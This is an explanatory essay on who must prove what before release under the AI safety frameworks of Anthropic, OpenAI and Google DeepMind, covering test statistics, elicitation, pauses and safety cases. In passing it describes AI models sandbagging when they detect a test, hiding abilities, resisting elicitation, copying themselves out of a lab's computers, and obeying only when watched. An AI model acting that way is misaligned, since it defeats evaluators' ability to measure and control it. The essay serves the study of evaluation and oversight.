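# Who must prove what before an AI release: the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

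## How a safety framework can place the burden of proof

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how an AI company will look for severe risks in its most capable models and what protections it will add when it finds them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three acted voluntarily. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with such a policy. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though each developer still defines its own thresholds.

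The three frameworks share a basic form: if a model can do X, the company must have protection Y in place. X is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that calls for stronger protection. A typical one is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic has used the term Capability Threshold, OpenAI speaks of High and Critical capability, and Google DeepMind of Critical Capability Levels. Y is a set of safeguards. Some, such as filters and monitoring, stop users from getting dangerous help. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that ability is only an indirect proxy for risk, but it found that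 companies use capability thresholds more than any other kind.

The framework then depends on the company being able to tell whether a model can do X, and often it can't tell for certain. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives three reasons. First, thresholds are fairly abstract. Second, tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. Nobody can check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with the model's help, so testers check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Third, no company can run its tests constantly. When the results leave room for doubt, what happens to the model depends on who has to prove what.

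### Ruling in and ruling out

The phrases "rule out" and "rule in" come from medicine. A sensitive test seldom misses a disease, so a negative result rules the disease out. A specific test seldom raises a false alarm, so a positive result rules it in. Doctors remember the pair as SNOUT and SPIN. But according to *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, a negative result on a sensitive test is reassuring only where the disease is uncommon.

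People who test AI models use the same language about scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, defines "rule in" and "rule out" thresholds as scores that give high confidence that a worrying capability is present or absent. Its worked example is a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The test is much easier than helping someone at a real bench, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks that ability, but a score above 60% is only minor evidence that a model has it. Such a test can therefore rule the capability out but not in, a limit that Luca Righetti had already noticed in most tests of this kind in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). Some tests have both thresholds. For a set of virology tasks in its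 May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic treated a score under 50% as ruling the capability out, a score over 80% as ruling it in, and anything in between as calling for more evaluation.

The phrases can also describe two ways for company policy to place the burden of proof. A rule-in standard applies restrictions only once evidence shows that a model is dangerous, while a rule-out standard applies them until the developer has shown that the model is not dangerous, or is safe enough. Criminal courts use the first approach and drug licensing uses the second. The two standards give the same answer when the evidence is clear, but opposite answers in the range between 50% and 80%. A rule-in standard will sometimes let through a dangerous model because the tests missed its ability, and a rule-out standard will sometimes hold back a harmless model because its developer could not prove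 that it lacked a dangerous ability.

### A model that fails fifty times

Suppose a company gives a new model a weapons-related task 50 times, and the model fails every time. How sure can the company be that the model cannot do the task?

If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)^50 = 0.05, and p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), which is about 5.8%. Medical statisticians use the same formula when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* shows. Fifty failures are compatible with a model that succeeds about once in seventeen attempts. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would fail all 50 trials about 60% of the time. To bring the bound below 1%, the company needs 299 trials without a success, and to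 bring it below 0.1% it needs nearly 3,000. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in 1983, with the seminal discussion of why zero observed events do not mean zero risk.

Under a rule-in standard, the company may release this model without restrictions because no test has shown any danger. Under a rule-out standard, the answer depends on the success rate the company will tolerate. The 50 trials are enough if it tolerates 10%, but if it tolerates only 1%, the restrictions stay until the company runs another 249 trials without a success or finds other proof.

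Whether a 1% success rate matters is debatable. A user who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic preferred the average score on one biology test to the best of 30 attempts, reasoning that an attacker could not tell which answers were right.

Another way to judge the 50 failures is by how much they should change anyone's opinion. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a worrying success rate with an acceptable one half as large, dividing the probability of a clean record under the worrying rate by its probability under the acceptable rate. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio after 50 trials is 0.78, which lowers the odds of the worrying rate by less than a quarter. *The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue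 pathology* cites a convention in diagnostic medicine that a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence for ruling out a disease. Kaur calculates that reaching that threshold at these rates takes 458 trials. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean record over 100,000 trials cannot halve its odds, and Kaur concludes that other kinds of evidence must then carry the burden of proof.

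Real test reports are often weaker than the made-up one. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi checked published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and all test the same thing, so it cannot be applied directly to the figures compared in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026): an OpenAI result came from repeated runs at a single task, an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each, and a Google report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty.

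A worse problem, which more trials cannot fix, is that the 5.8% bounds the model's success rate only with the prompts, tools and scoring the testers used. As Kaur puts it, the rate is not a property of the model alone. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it can change a score greatly. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Righetti gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo. Several months after its release, a security team at Google connected it to specialised debugging tools and raised its score on a cyberattack benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. If the 50 failures came from poor prompts, another thousand trials with the same prompts would only give a tighter bound on the wrong quantity. The model may also have refused the task because of its safety training, or done badly on purpose because it detected the test. Reviewers of drug trials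 face a similar problem. When a trial finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

Poor elicitation works in the company's favour under a rule-in standard, because a test that finds no dangerous capability in a model doesn't restrict its release. Under a rule-out standard, the company has to defend its testing as well as its results. Even a careful company can make mistakes in testing. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found oversights late in its testing of Claude Mythos Preview that "had put us at risk of underestimating model capabilities."

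A developer who must prove a negative therefore needs more than a score. It needs a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This is usually called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches one that rests on an "inability argument", which claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer supports this claim with evidence that the model crosses none of the red lines on a list. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls for a large margin of safety in any such argument, because people may find ways to make the model more capable after its release.

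### Four questions for any version

A framework has several points at which somebody has to prove something. Four questions bring them out.

1. Must the developer show that the model is under the threshold, or must tests show that it is over? Amazon's framework, which METR quotes, is a plain case of the rule-in standard: its developers add safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Many clauses are harder to place. A promise about models that "reach" a threshold, the verb in OpenAI's 2025 framework, concerns a fact about the model, and leaves open who has to establish that fact and how firmly.

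2. What is the default rule, meaning what happens when the evidence settles nothing either way? The 50-trial model is in this position, and so is any model that scores between the two cut-offs. "Test further" is a common instruction, but it tells the testers what to do next and leaves the release date untouched. The company might release the model in the meantime, or hold it back, or treat it as over the threshold because it cannot show that it is under (a precautionary designation). The default rule matters more as models improve. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult."

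3. What must the company show about its safeguards before release? The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) separates frameworks that list the safeguards for each threshold from frameworks that call for a second assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in place. A company can satisfy a list by installing what is on it. A second assessment puts it to the proof again, and the statistics are just as unforgiving here: testers who fail 50 times to get past a filter have shown only that their method works less than about 5.8% of the time.

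4. Is the clause a duty, an aim or a recommendation, and who decides? "We will", "we aim to" and "developers should" can stand in front of identical demands. xAI's framework, in the passage METR quotes, covers procedures that the company "may utilize". In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a table of thresholds and protections stands under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". As for who decides, it is usually someone inside the company. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. A rule-out standard is a good deal softer when the party that carries the burden of proof also judges whether it has met it.

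The answers need not agree. A company can wait for tests to show that a model is over a threshold, which is a rule-in standard, and then forbid release until it has shown that the safeguards are good enough, which is a rule-out standard. The 50-trial model would never reach that second, stricter requirement. Another company could presume that every new model is over the threshold until proven otherwise, and then require only a fixed list of filters. It is not obvious which framework is more cautious, because the first is stricter with a model that everyone knows to be dangerous and the second is stricter with a model that nobody is sure about.

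A single framework can also set different burdens of proof for different kinds of risk. Under the rules Anthropic described in May 2025, if a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Other thresholds mainly required set levels of protection. A company can also change what it sets out to prove. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its reports would put less weight on "rule-in" and "rule-out", because its policy now required it to judge the overall level of risk, not only to determine which thresholds a model had crossed and whether the matching protections were in place.

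## 2023: the first policies made test results the trigger

In April 2023, before the frameworks existed, Akash's *Reframing the burden of proof* objected to a growing habit among people who test AI models of assuming that a model should be treated as safe if they found no evidence of danger. Akash wanted developers to have to produce evidence of safety and a government body to review it, much as American drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before they sell a medicine. Akash argued that human extinction would be a far greater loss than getting safe AI years or decades late, and that tests might miss a danger that appears suddenly or one that a model has reason to hide. Akash also thought developers should have to do the proving because they have more money, expertise and access to the models than outside auditors.

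One commenter read this as a ban on all AI development, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. If regulators enforced the rule less literally, the commenter expected either a six-thousand-page filing that only large companies could afford to write, or a proof of something narrow, such as that a model never produces a racial slur. Another commenter preferred the phrase "burden of evidence" and guessed that developers would meet it by reporting how hard they had tried to break their own model without finding a problem. Another worry was that strict rules might stop a responsible developer from being first to build very powerful AI and leave that to a less responsible one. Even some who agreed with Akash disliked the comparison with drug regulation, because the FDA has a record of holding back safe and useful medicines.

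Akash conceded that nobody yet had concrete answers about what evidence would be enough, and wanted to err on the side of caution until somebody did. The objection about a ban is strongest if "prove" means certainty. Drug regulators accept less than certainty, but they can say what evidence they will accept, which nobody could do for AI in 2023.

METR, then called ARC Evals, wrote *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate enough, developers would "halt AI development in cases where we do see dangerous capabilities" and continue in all other cases. This is a rule-in standard, and the compromise depends on how accurate the tests are. METR acknowledged that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably gave early warning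 without constant false alarms.

### Anthropic's levels and tests

Anthropic developed its own policy with METR's advice and put it into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models, such as a chess program, that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, by which Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous ability but were too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without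 human help.

Anthropic compared the risk of misuse with the risk from search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each developer excuses its own dangerous model by pointing to someone else's.

For each level, Anthropic had to have containment measures, mostly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and each higher level before it trained a model at the level below.

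Anthropic specified its test for autonomy in advance, listing five sample tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One task was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Another was to write a simple worm that spread a language model across badly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a 10% success rate could easily be improved. A model that passed at least half the tasks reached the warning threshold.

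The rule is fairly sensitive. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of tries at every task will pass any one task with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and will pass at least three of the five about 77% of the time. At a true rate of 20%, it will meet the threshold about 99% of the time. But *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with British government guidance by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticised the cut-off as "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". It preferred thresholds based on absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of a biological catastrophe.

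In September 2023, Anthropic's policy had a test for only one of its two ASL-3 risks, autonomy, and the five tasks in that test were placeholders. For misuse, Anthropic promised to develop a test with biosecurity experts. Together they would first identify the likely attacks, then the abilities that would make those attacks easier, and finally the measurements that would reveal those abilities. Anthropic warned of fundamental disagreements at every stage.

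### What a sixfold buffer does

Anthropic designed its tests to give a positive result before a model became dangerous, since a later warning would come too late. It aimed for a sixfold gap between the two points in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without improvements in training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools.

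If the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means the test starts to give positive results at 10 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at just under 10 units and gets a negative result. The next test is due at just under 40 units and gives a positive result, while the model is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. Anthropic wanted that gap so that training could safely continue while its staff ran the tests.

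Now suppose the buffer is only threefold. The test starts to detect the danger at 20 units, but a clean result at just under 20 allows training to continue until just under 80, so the model passes 60 units undetected. Anthropic would find out at the next test. Its procedure was then to lock down access to the weights at once and bring in senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

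The buffer makes a clean result stronger evidence of safety, because a model that fails a test set well below the dangerous level is probably some distance from that level. But the buffer does not change the burden of proof. Anthropic could continue training after a clean result without first showing anyone that the gap was sixfold. It chose the 50% cut-off on the autonomy tasks as a conservative figure to provide the buffer, but gave no calculation connecting half the tasks to a sixfold difference in compute. It also admitted that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

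### The pause, and who could end it

Once a test came back positive, the burden of proof moved to Anthropic. If ASL-3 security was ready, training could continue with it in place. If it wasn't, training stopped while Anthropic worked out whether the result was a false positive. To restart without the extra security, the company had to confirm that the model neither posed the next level's risks nor came close to posing them, write new tests, and amend the policy with its board's approval. This was a fairly strict rule-out standard, but it applied only after a positive test result.

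Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

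The commitment included an exception that addressed the worry about less careful rivals. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. METR suggested a broader exception, under which a developer might continue building if it judged the risk from its competitors unacceptable, had tried everything else, and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

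Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, wrote of that wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He said the aim was to make companies work harder on protections and to try out rules that governments might adopt. He also thought the wording reflected too much confidence in how much the world would learn about AI risk from tests, and in policymakers' appetite for an "assume AI is dangerous until proven safe" attitude. By then he wanted looser commitments, and Anthropic's bold type in 2023 gave readers good reason to take the pause more seriously than he did.

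*What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, an introductory explainer, records critics' objections at the time that these policies shift the burden of proof from the people building AI to the people worried about safety, and that they are promissory notes more than policies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy to offer, whereas a company with an RSP could build a bigger model only if its test results allowed it. The critics are right about the burden of proof until a test indicates danger, after which the burden falls on the company. The strength of their objection therefore depends on whether the tests detect danger when it is present.

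### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Under it, OpenAI scores a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The model gets no overall level. For weapons, Low means the model helps no more than a textbook or a search engine, and Medium means it gives real help to experts. A High model can enable someone with an introductory biology course to create a threat, and a Critical model can enable anyone to do so.

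Each category has two scores. For the score before mitigation, OpenAI's testers look for the worst case they know how to produce, including with versions of the model that have no safety measures and are fine-tuned for the misuse in question. For the score after mitigation, they run the same tests with the safety measures in place. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any significant change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's. The highest score in any category determines what OpenAI may do.

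| Highest score | If it is the score before mitigation | If it is the score after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or below | No added requirement | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High | OpenAI must harden its security against theft | OpenAI may develop the model further but not deploy it |
| Critical | OpenAI also needs dependable evidence of alignment | OpenAI may neither deploy the model nor develop it further, except to make it safer |

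A model that could help a biology student make a weapon could therefore still go on sale if filters and refusals lowered its score to Medium. Restricting it to trusted customers might also count as a mitigation.

OpenAI stated its restriction on deployment in two ways that place the burden of proof differently. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" sounds like a rule-out standard, because a model needs a good enough score to be released. The next sentence begins "In other words" but sets a trigger, because it describes what happens if OpenAI reaches, or expects to reach, a High score before mitigation. If a model's score is in doubt, the first sentence suggests holding the model back, while the second suggests releasing it.

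The worked example at the end of the document supports the reading that test results trigger the restrictions. The Preparedness team, which runs the tests, writes a case with evidence that a newly trained model has reached High in persuasion. The restrictions apply only after the chair of an internal Safety Advisory Group accepts that evidence and OpenAI's leadership agrees. The people who want to raise the score therefore have to make the case for it, but a Low score in the sample scorecard also rests on tests. In one of them, trained biologists do no better with the model than with a search engine alone.

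At the Critical level, the wording is much closer to a rule-out standard. OpenAI would continue to make such a model more capable only "if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that this was safe. It added that "we need dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned" not to start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly tells it to. A Critical model might be able to copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, so the evidence would have to show that it would not try this unprompted. This is the most direct requirement in either company's 2023 document that a developer prove something about a model's intentions. Anthropic had a similar idea, an "affirmative case" that its models would not undermine safety measures of their own accord, but offered it only as an early guess about ASL-4.

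OpenAI did not explain what would make the evidence dependable or who would judge it. The clause also applies only to models that have already scored Critical, and a model that was good at hiding its abilities might never receive that score. The limit on development has another weakness because it uses the score after mitigation. OpenAI could keep training a model with Critical abilities as long as its safety measures held, so it would be relying on those measures when their failure would matter most.

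OpenAI used forecasts to avoid detecting dangers too late. In a second worked example, the team discovers a better way of prompting and projects that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. That forecast alone is enough to halt training until mitigations are ready. Like Anthropic's buffer, this lets the company restrict a model before it becomes dangerous. But someone still has to forecast danger, and OpenAI did not require a forecast of safety before training could begin.

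### The four questions put to both

Both companies used a rule-in standard for the threshold. Anthropic's sample test had five tasks with ten tries each, so a model that failed every attempt would have produced the fifty failures of the earlier example. It would have stayed at ASL-2, and nobody would have had to work out how high its true success rate could still be. OpenAI's scoring would have worked much the same way, since no evidence would have supported a higher score.

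Neither company wrote a default rule for inconclusive test results. Anthropic did require training to stay paused after an alarm until the company had an answer, but a model that passed two of the five tasks counted as below the cut-off. OpenAI's decision-makers would have had to choose between two adjacent scores with no instruction about which to prefer, beyond a general remark that tracking each category separately would "err on the side of safety".

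The demands on safeguards were stricter. Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had attacked it, with all its protections on, for at least many dozens of hours in each subject and failed to get seriously dangerous help. Anthropic noted that this went further than promising to run such a test. OpenAI required the second score to come down. Both companies had to show that their safeguards worked, and the evidence was again a record of failed attempts. Anthropic acknowledged this limit, writing that affirmative evidence that a model is safe "is generally not possible today".

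Both companies mostly phrased their policies as commitments, using "we commit" and "we will", though OpenAI was less consistent. One passage makes a post-mitigation score of Medium a condition of deployment, while another says "we are aiming" for it. Both companies kept the final decision internal. Anthropic appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer, who reported to the board every quarter, but did not say who would decide whether an alarm was false. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The Safety Advisory Group could recommend a pause but not impose one, and OpenAI stated that leadership could decide without the group. The process did not favor caution, because a decision to release went through the same steps as a decision to restrict.

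### Anthropic's first year under the policy

Anthropic described its tests differently after running them. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in May 2024, acknowledged that testers cannot guarantee they have drawn out everything a model can do. The company could find no clear line between trying very hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. It still thought it useful to decide in advance which scores would count as alarming, even if some of the cut-offs might be crude or arbitrary, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to relax its standards once it has seen the results.

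In the same post, Anthropic restated the policy in terms that version 1.0 had not used. It now committed "to demonstrating that the Red Line Capabilities are not present in models", and to acting as if they were present when it could not show that they were absent. Red Line Capabilities are the abilities that would call for ASL-3 protection. This commitment supplies the missing default rule and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

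In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed tests with a more flexible system and listed the places where it had fallen short of version 1.0. One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline because the teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic extended the interval to six months. It had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with better ones without amending the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required. Both shortfalls were minor, and the second probably improved the testing.

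The remaining two affect how far a clean result could be trusted. Some tests had lacked basic methods of drawing out ability, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A test without them is less likely to detect a dangerous ability. Version 1.0 had called for something close to the best methods Anthropic knew. Anthropic thought it was unlikely that it had seriously underestimated a model, and said it had disclosed the gaps in its internal report.

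The tests in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal as long as models improved smoothly with scale, and thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later. That may well have been right about the models of 2024. But because the gap between the test and the danger was unknown, a clean result in that domain showed that the model had failed the test, but not how far it was from being dangerous.

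## 2024: Google DeepMind's first framework and Anthropic's affirmative case

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, the same month Anthropic restated its policy as a duty to show that dangerous abilities were absent. The two companies were moving in opposite directions on the burden of proof.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is a short document. The company called it exploratory and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. It saw no hurry because it considered the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models" (quoted in Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*).

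To set a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm in a field, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. It listed seven levels in four fields. The two for biology were helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat and helping someone with a PhD develop a new one. The two for cybersecurity were automating attacks on poorly defended organizations and enabling an amateur to carry out a severe attack, such as one on critical national infrastructure. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The two for AI research were greatly speeding it up, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, and automating it completely. All seven dealt with people misusing or mismanaging a model. Google DeepMind left the danger of a model acting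 against humans on its own to a later version of the framework.

### An alarm with no margin

Google DeepMind relied on "early warning evaluations", tests that a model should pass before it reaches a Critical Capability Level, so a pass suggests that the model is approaching the level. The company wanted to be confident that a model would pass while it was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the level. It was "aiming" to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

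Suppose again that the danger begins at 60 units of effective compute and the test starts to give warnings at 10. If Google DeepMind tests a model at just under 10 units and gets no warning, the next test is due at just under 60, so the warning comes as the model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's 2023 policy had the same sixfold buffer but a fourfold interval, which left a 1.5-fold margin while staff ran the tests. Google DeepMind's figures leave no margin in the worst case, so a test that is slightly late or slightly too hard would let the model pass the dangerous level unnoticed.

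Google DeepMind promised that after a warning it would "formulate a response plan". It had drawn up one scale of security measures, from ordinary industry practice to hardware that prevents nearly everyone from accessing the weights, and another of deployment measures. It had not matched the Critical Capability Levels to points on either scale, and listed that as future work. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, had both said in advance what they would do after a dangerous result.

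If the warning came before protections were ready, Google DeepMind would either pause development or deployment or "implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early-warning test. The second option is reasonable up to a point, because early-warning tests are meant to be oversensitive and a more precise one may well show that the alarm was false. But under its 2023 procedure, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated an alarm, unless the stronger security was already in place, whereas Google DeepMind could run the more precise test instead of stopping. In either case, Google DeepMind's stated goal was that no model would reach a Critical Capability Level without "appropriate" security and that nobody would deploy such a model without "appropriate" mitigations, but it did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

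The framework set a rule-out standard in only one place, the third of the four steps on its deployment scale. At that step, the company would set a target for the strength of its safeguards, based on a safety case, and deploy the model only after a red team (testers who act as attackers) had shown that the safeguards met that target. No Critical Capability Level was tied to that step, so no model was certain to face the requirement.

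Everywhere else, the framework uses a rule-in standard, and a looser one than either rival had published in 2023. A model could fail the early-warning tests fifty times without triggering a response, and the document has no default rule for results that are hard to interpret. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary from the time, calls the separate category for AI research an improvement. The title of another, *DeepMind's “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, describes the promises fairly, but the thresholds less so.

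### The argument for moving the burden

A company that restricts a model only after a warning sign does not have to explain why the absence of one means the model is safe. Some researchers wanted companies to provide that explanation. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) proposed banning AI development above a set amount of computing power unless the developer supplied affirmative evidence of safety. *Affirmative safety*, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), developed the idea into a scheme for regulators.

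Wasil and colleagues take their model from the nuclear industry, where the designer of a reactor must show that serious damage to the core will happen less than once in 10,000 years. An AI regulator would likewise choose categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, and the developer would have to show that it stays below those limits. As illustrations, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

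Testing alone can't support numbers like these. By the formula used for the fifty failures, showing that a model's success rate at a single task is below 1 in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 trials without a success, and the success rate is only one part of the risk. Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about how the model works inside, how the developer trained it, and the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In one test they describe, the developer must examine the internals of two models that behave identically and identify the one that follows instructions only when it infers that its evaluator is paying attention. They concede that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Probably no developer in 2024 could have met their standard for a model powerful enough to need it, which could be seen as the purpose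 of the proposal or as the main objection to it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which adopts the approach, is more optimistic and predicts that developers would release models in phases and compete to write the most comprehensive safety cases.

Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also presume that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe enough. They add that to make a safety case, a company must justify its framework as well as follow it, explaining why it chose those thresholds and why a model below them is safe enough to deploy. Their sketch defines unacceptable risk as a one-in-ten-million or greater chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.

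Safety cases emerged in industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s. Critics had concluded that companies could follow design rules without thoroughly examining whether their systems were safe. In those industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case also involves assessing confidence in the argument and maintaining it throughout the system's life. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows the method works, although practitioners mostly think it does. They also warn that errors and confirmation bias can badly distort a safety case if no capable reviewer checks it.

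*Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, discusses this problem further. It notes that the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would concentrate on what could go wrong. The paper proposes using both. The developer would argue that the system is safe, outside experts would argue that it isn't, and an evaluator would decide after hearing both sides, as in a trial.

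### How an inability argument works and where it breaks

Clymer and colleagues sort the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds, which they illustrate with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of the security service says it is secure (deference). They expect developers to move through the four in that order as models become more powerful. In 2024, only inability arguments had well-established methods.

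An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if someone removes the model's restrictions. The table sets out its six parts, using terrorists who want a biological weapon as the example.

| What the developer must show | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A red team has listed the ways terrorists could use the model to get a weapon | The red team misses one |
| A model that fails certain safe stand-in tasks, such as questions about weapon development, could not help with any plan on the list | The tasks do not track the real ability |
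| The model fails those tasks even after the developer trains it on human demonstrations of them | There are too few trials to exclude an occasional success |
| That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has | The demonstrations are too few or too similar, the model could succeed by a method they do not include, or an advanced model resists the training |
| The model stays incapable for as long as it is in use | It learns from its users, or someone modifies it or gives it better tools |
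| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans | Attackers are more skilled or more persistent |

The argument works only if all six steps hold. A developer that was 95% sure of each step would be only about 74% sure of all six (0.95^6), if the steps were independent. If one step fails, the model may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is. Proving that a model has the ability is much easier, because one convincing demonstration is enough.

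Developers usually address this problem with a margin of safety. They also test the model on easier versions of the tasks, or on their component steps. If the model fails those too, small errors elsewhere in the argument matter less. This works well for a weak model. Clymer and colleagues consider GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but even for GPT-2 they find it hard to rule out surprises from later improvements in tools and prompting.

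The margin shrinks as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but poor at scaling to more capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues agree that developers will eventually need a different argument. A company that adopts a rule-out standard based on inability should therefore expect to be unable to meet it eventually, and should decide in advance what to do then.

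### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic made that decision in October 2024, when it introduced version 2.0 of its policy in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and named safety cases as an inspiration. AI Safety Levels now referred to sets of safeguards instead of kinds of model, and Anthropic tied them to individual abilities, much as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did.

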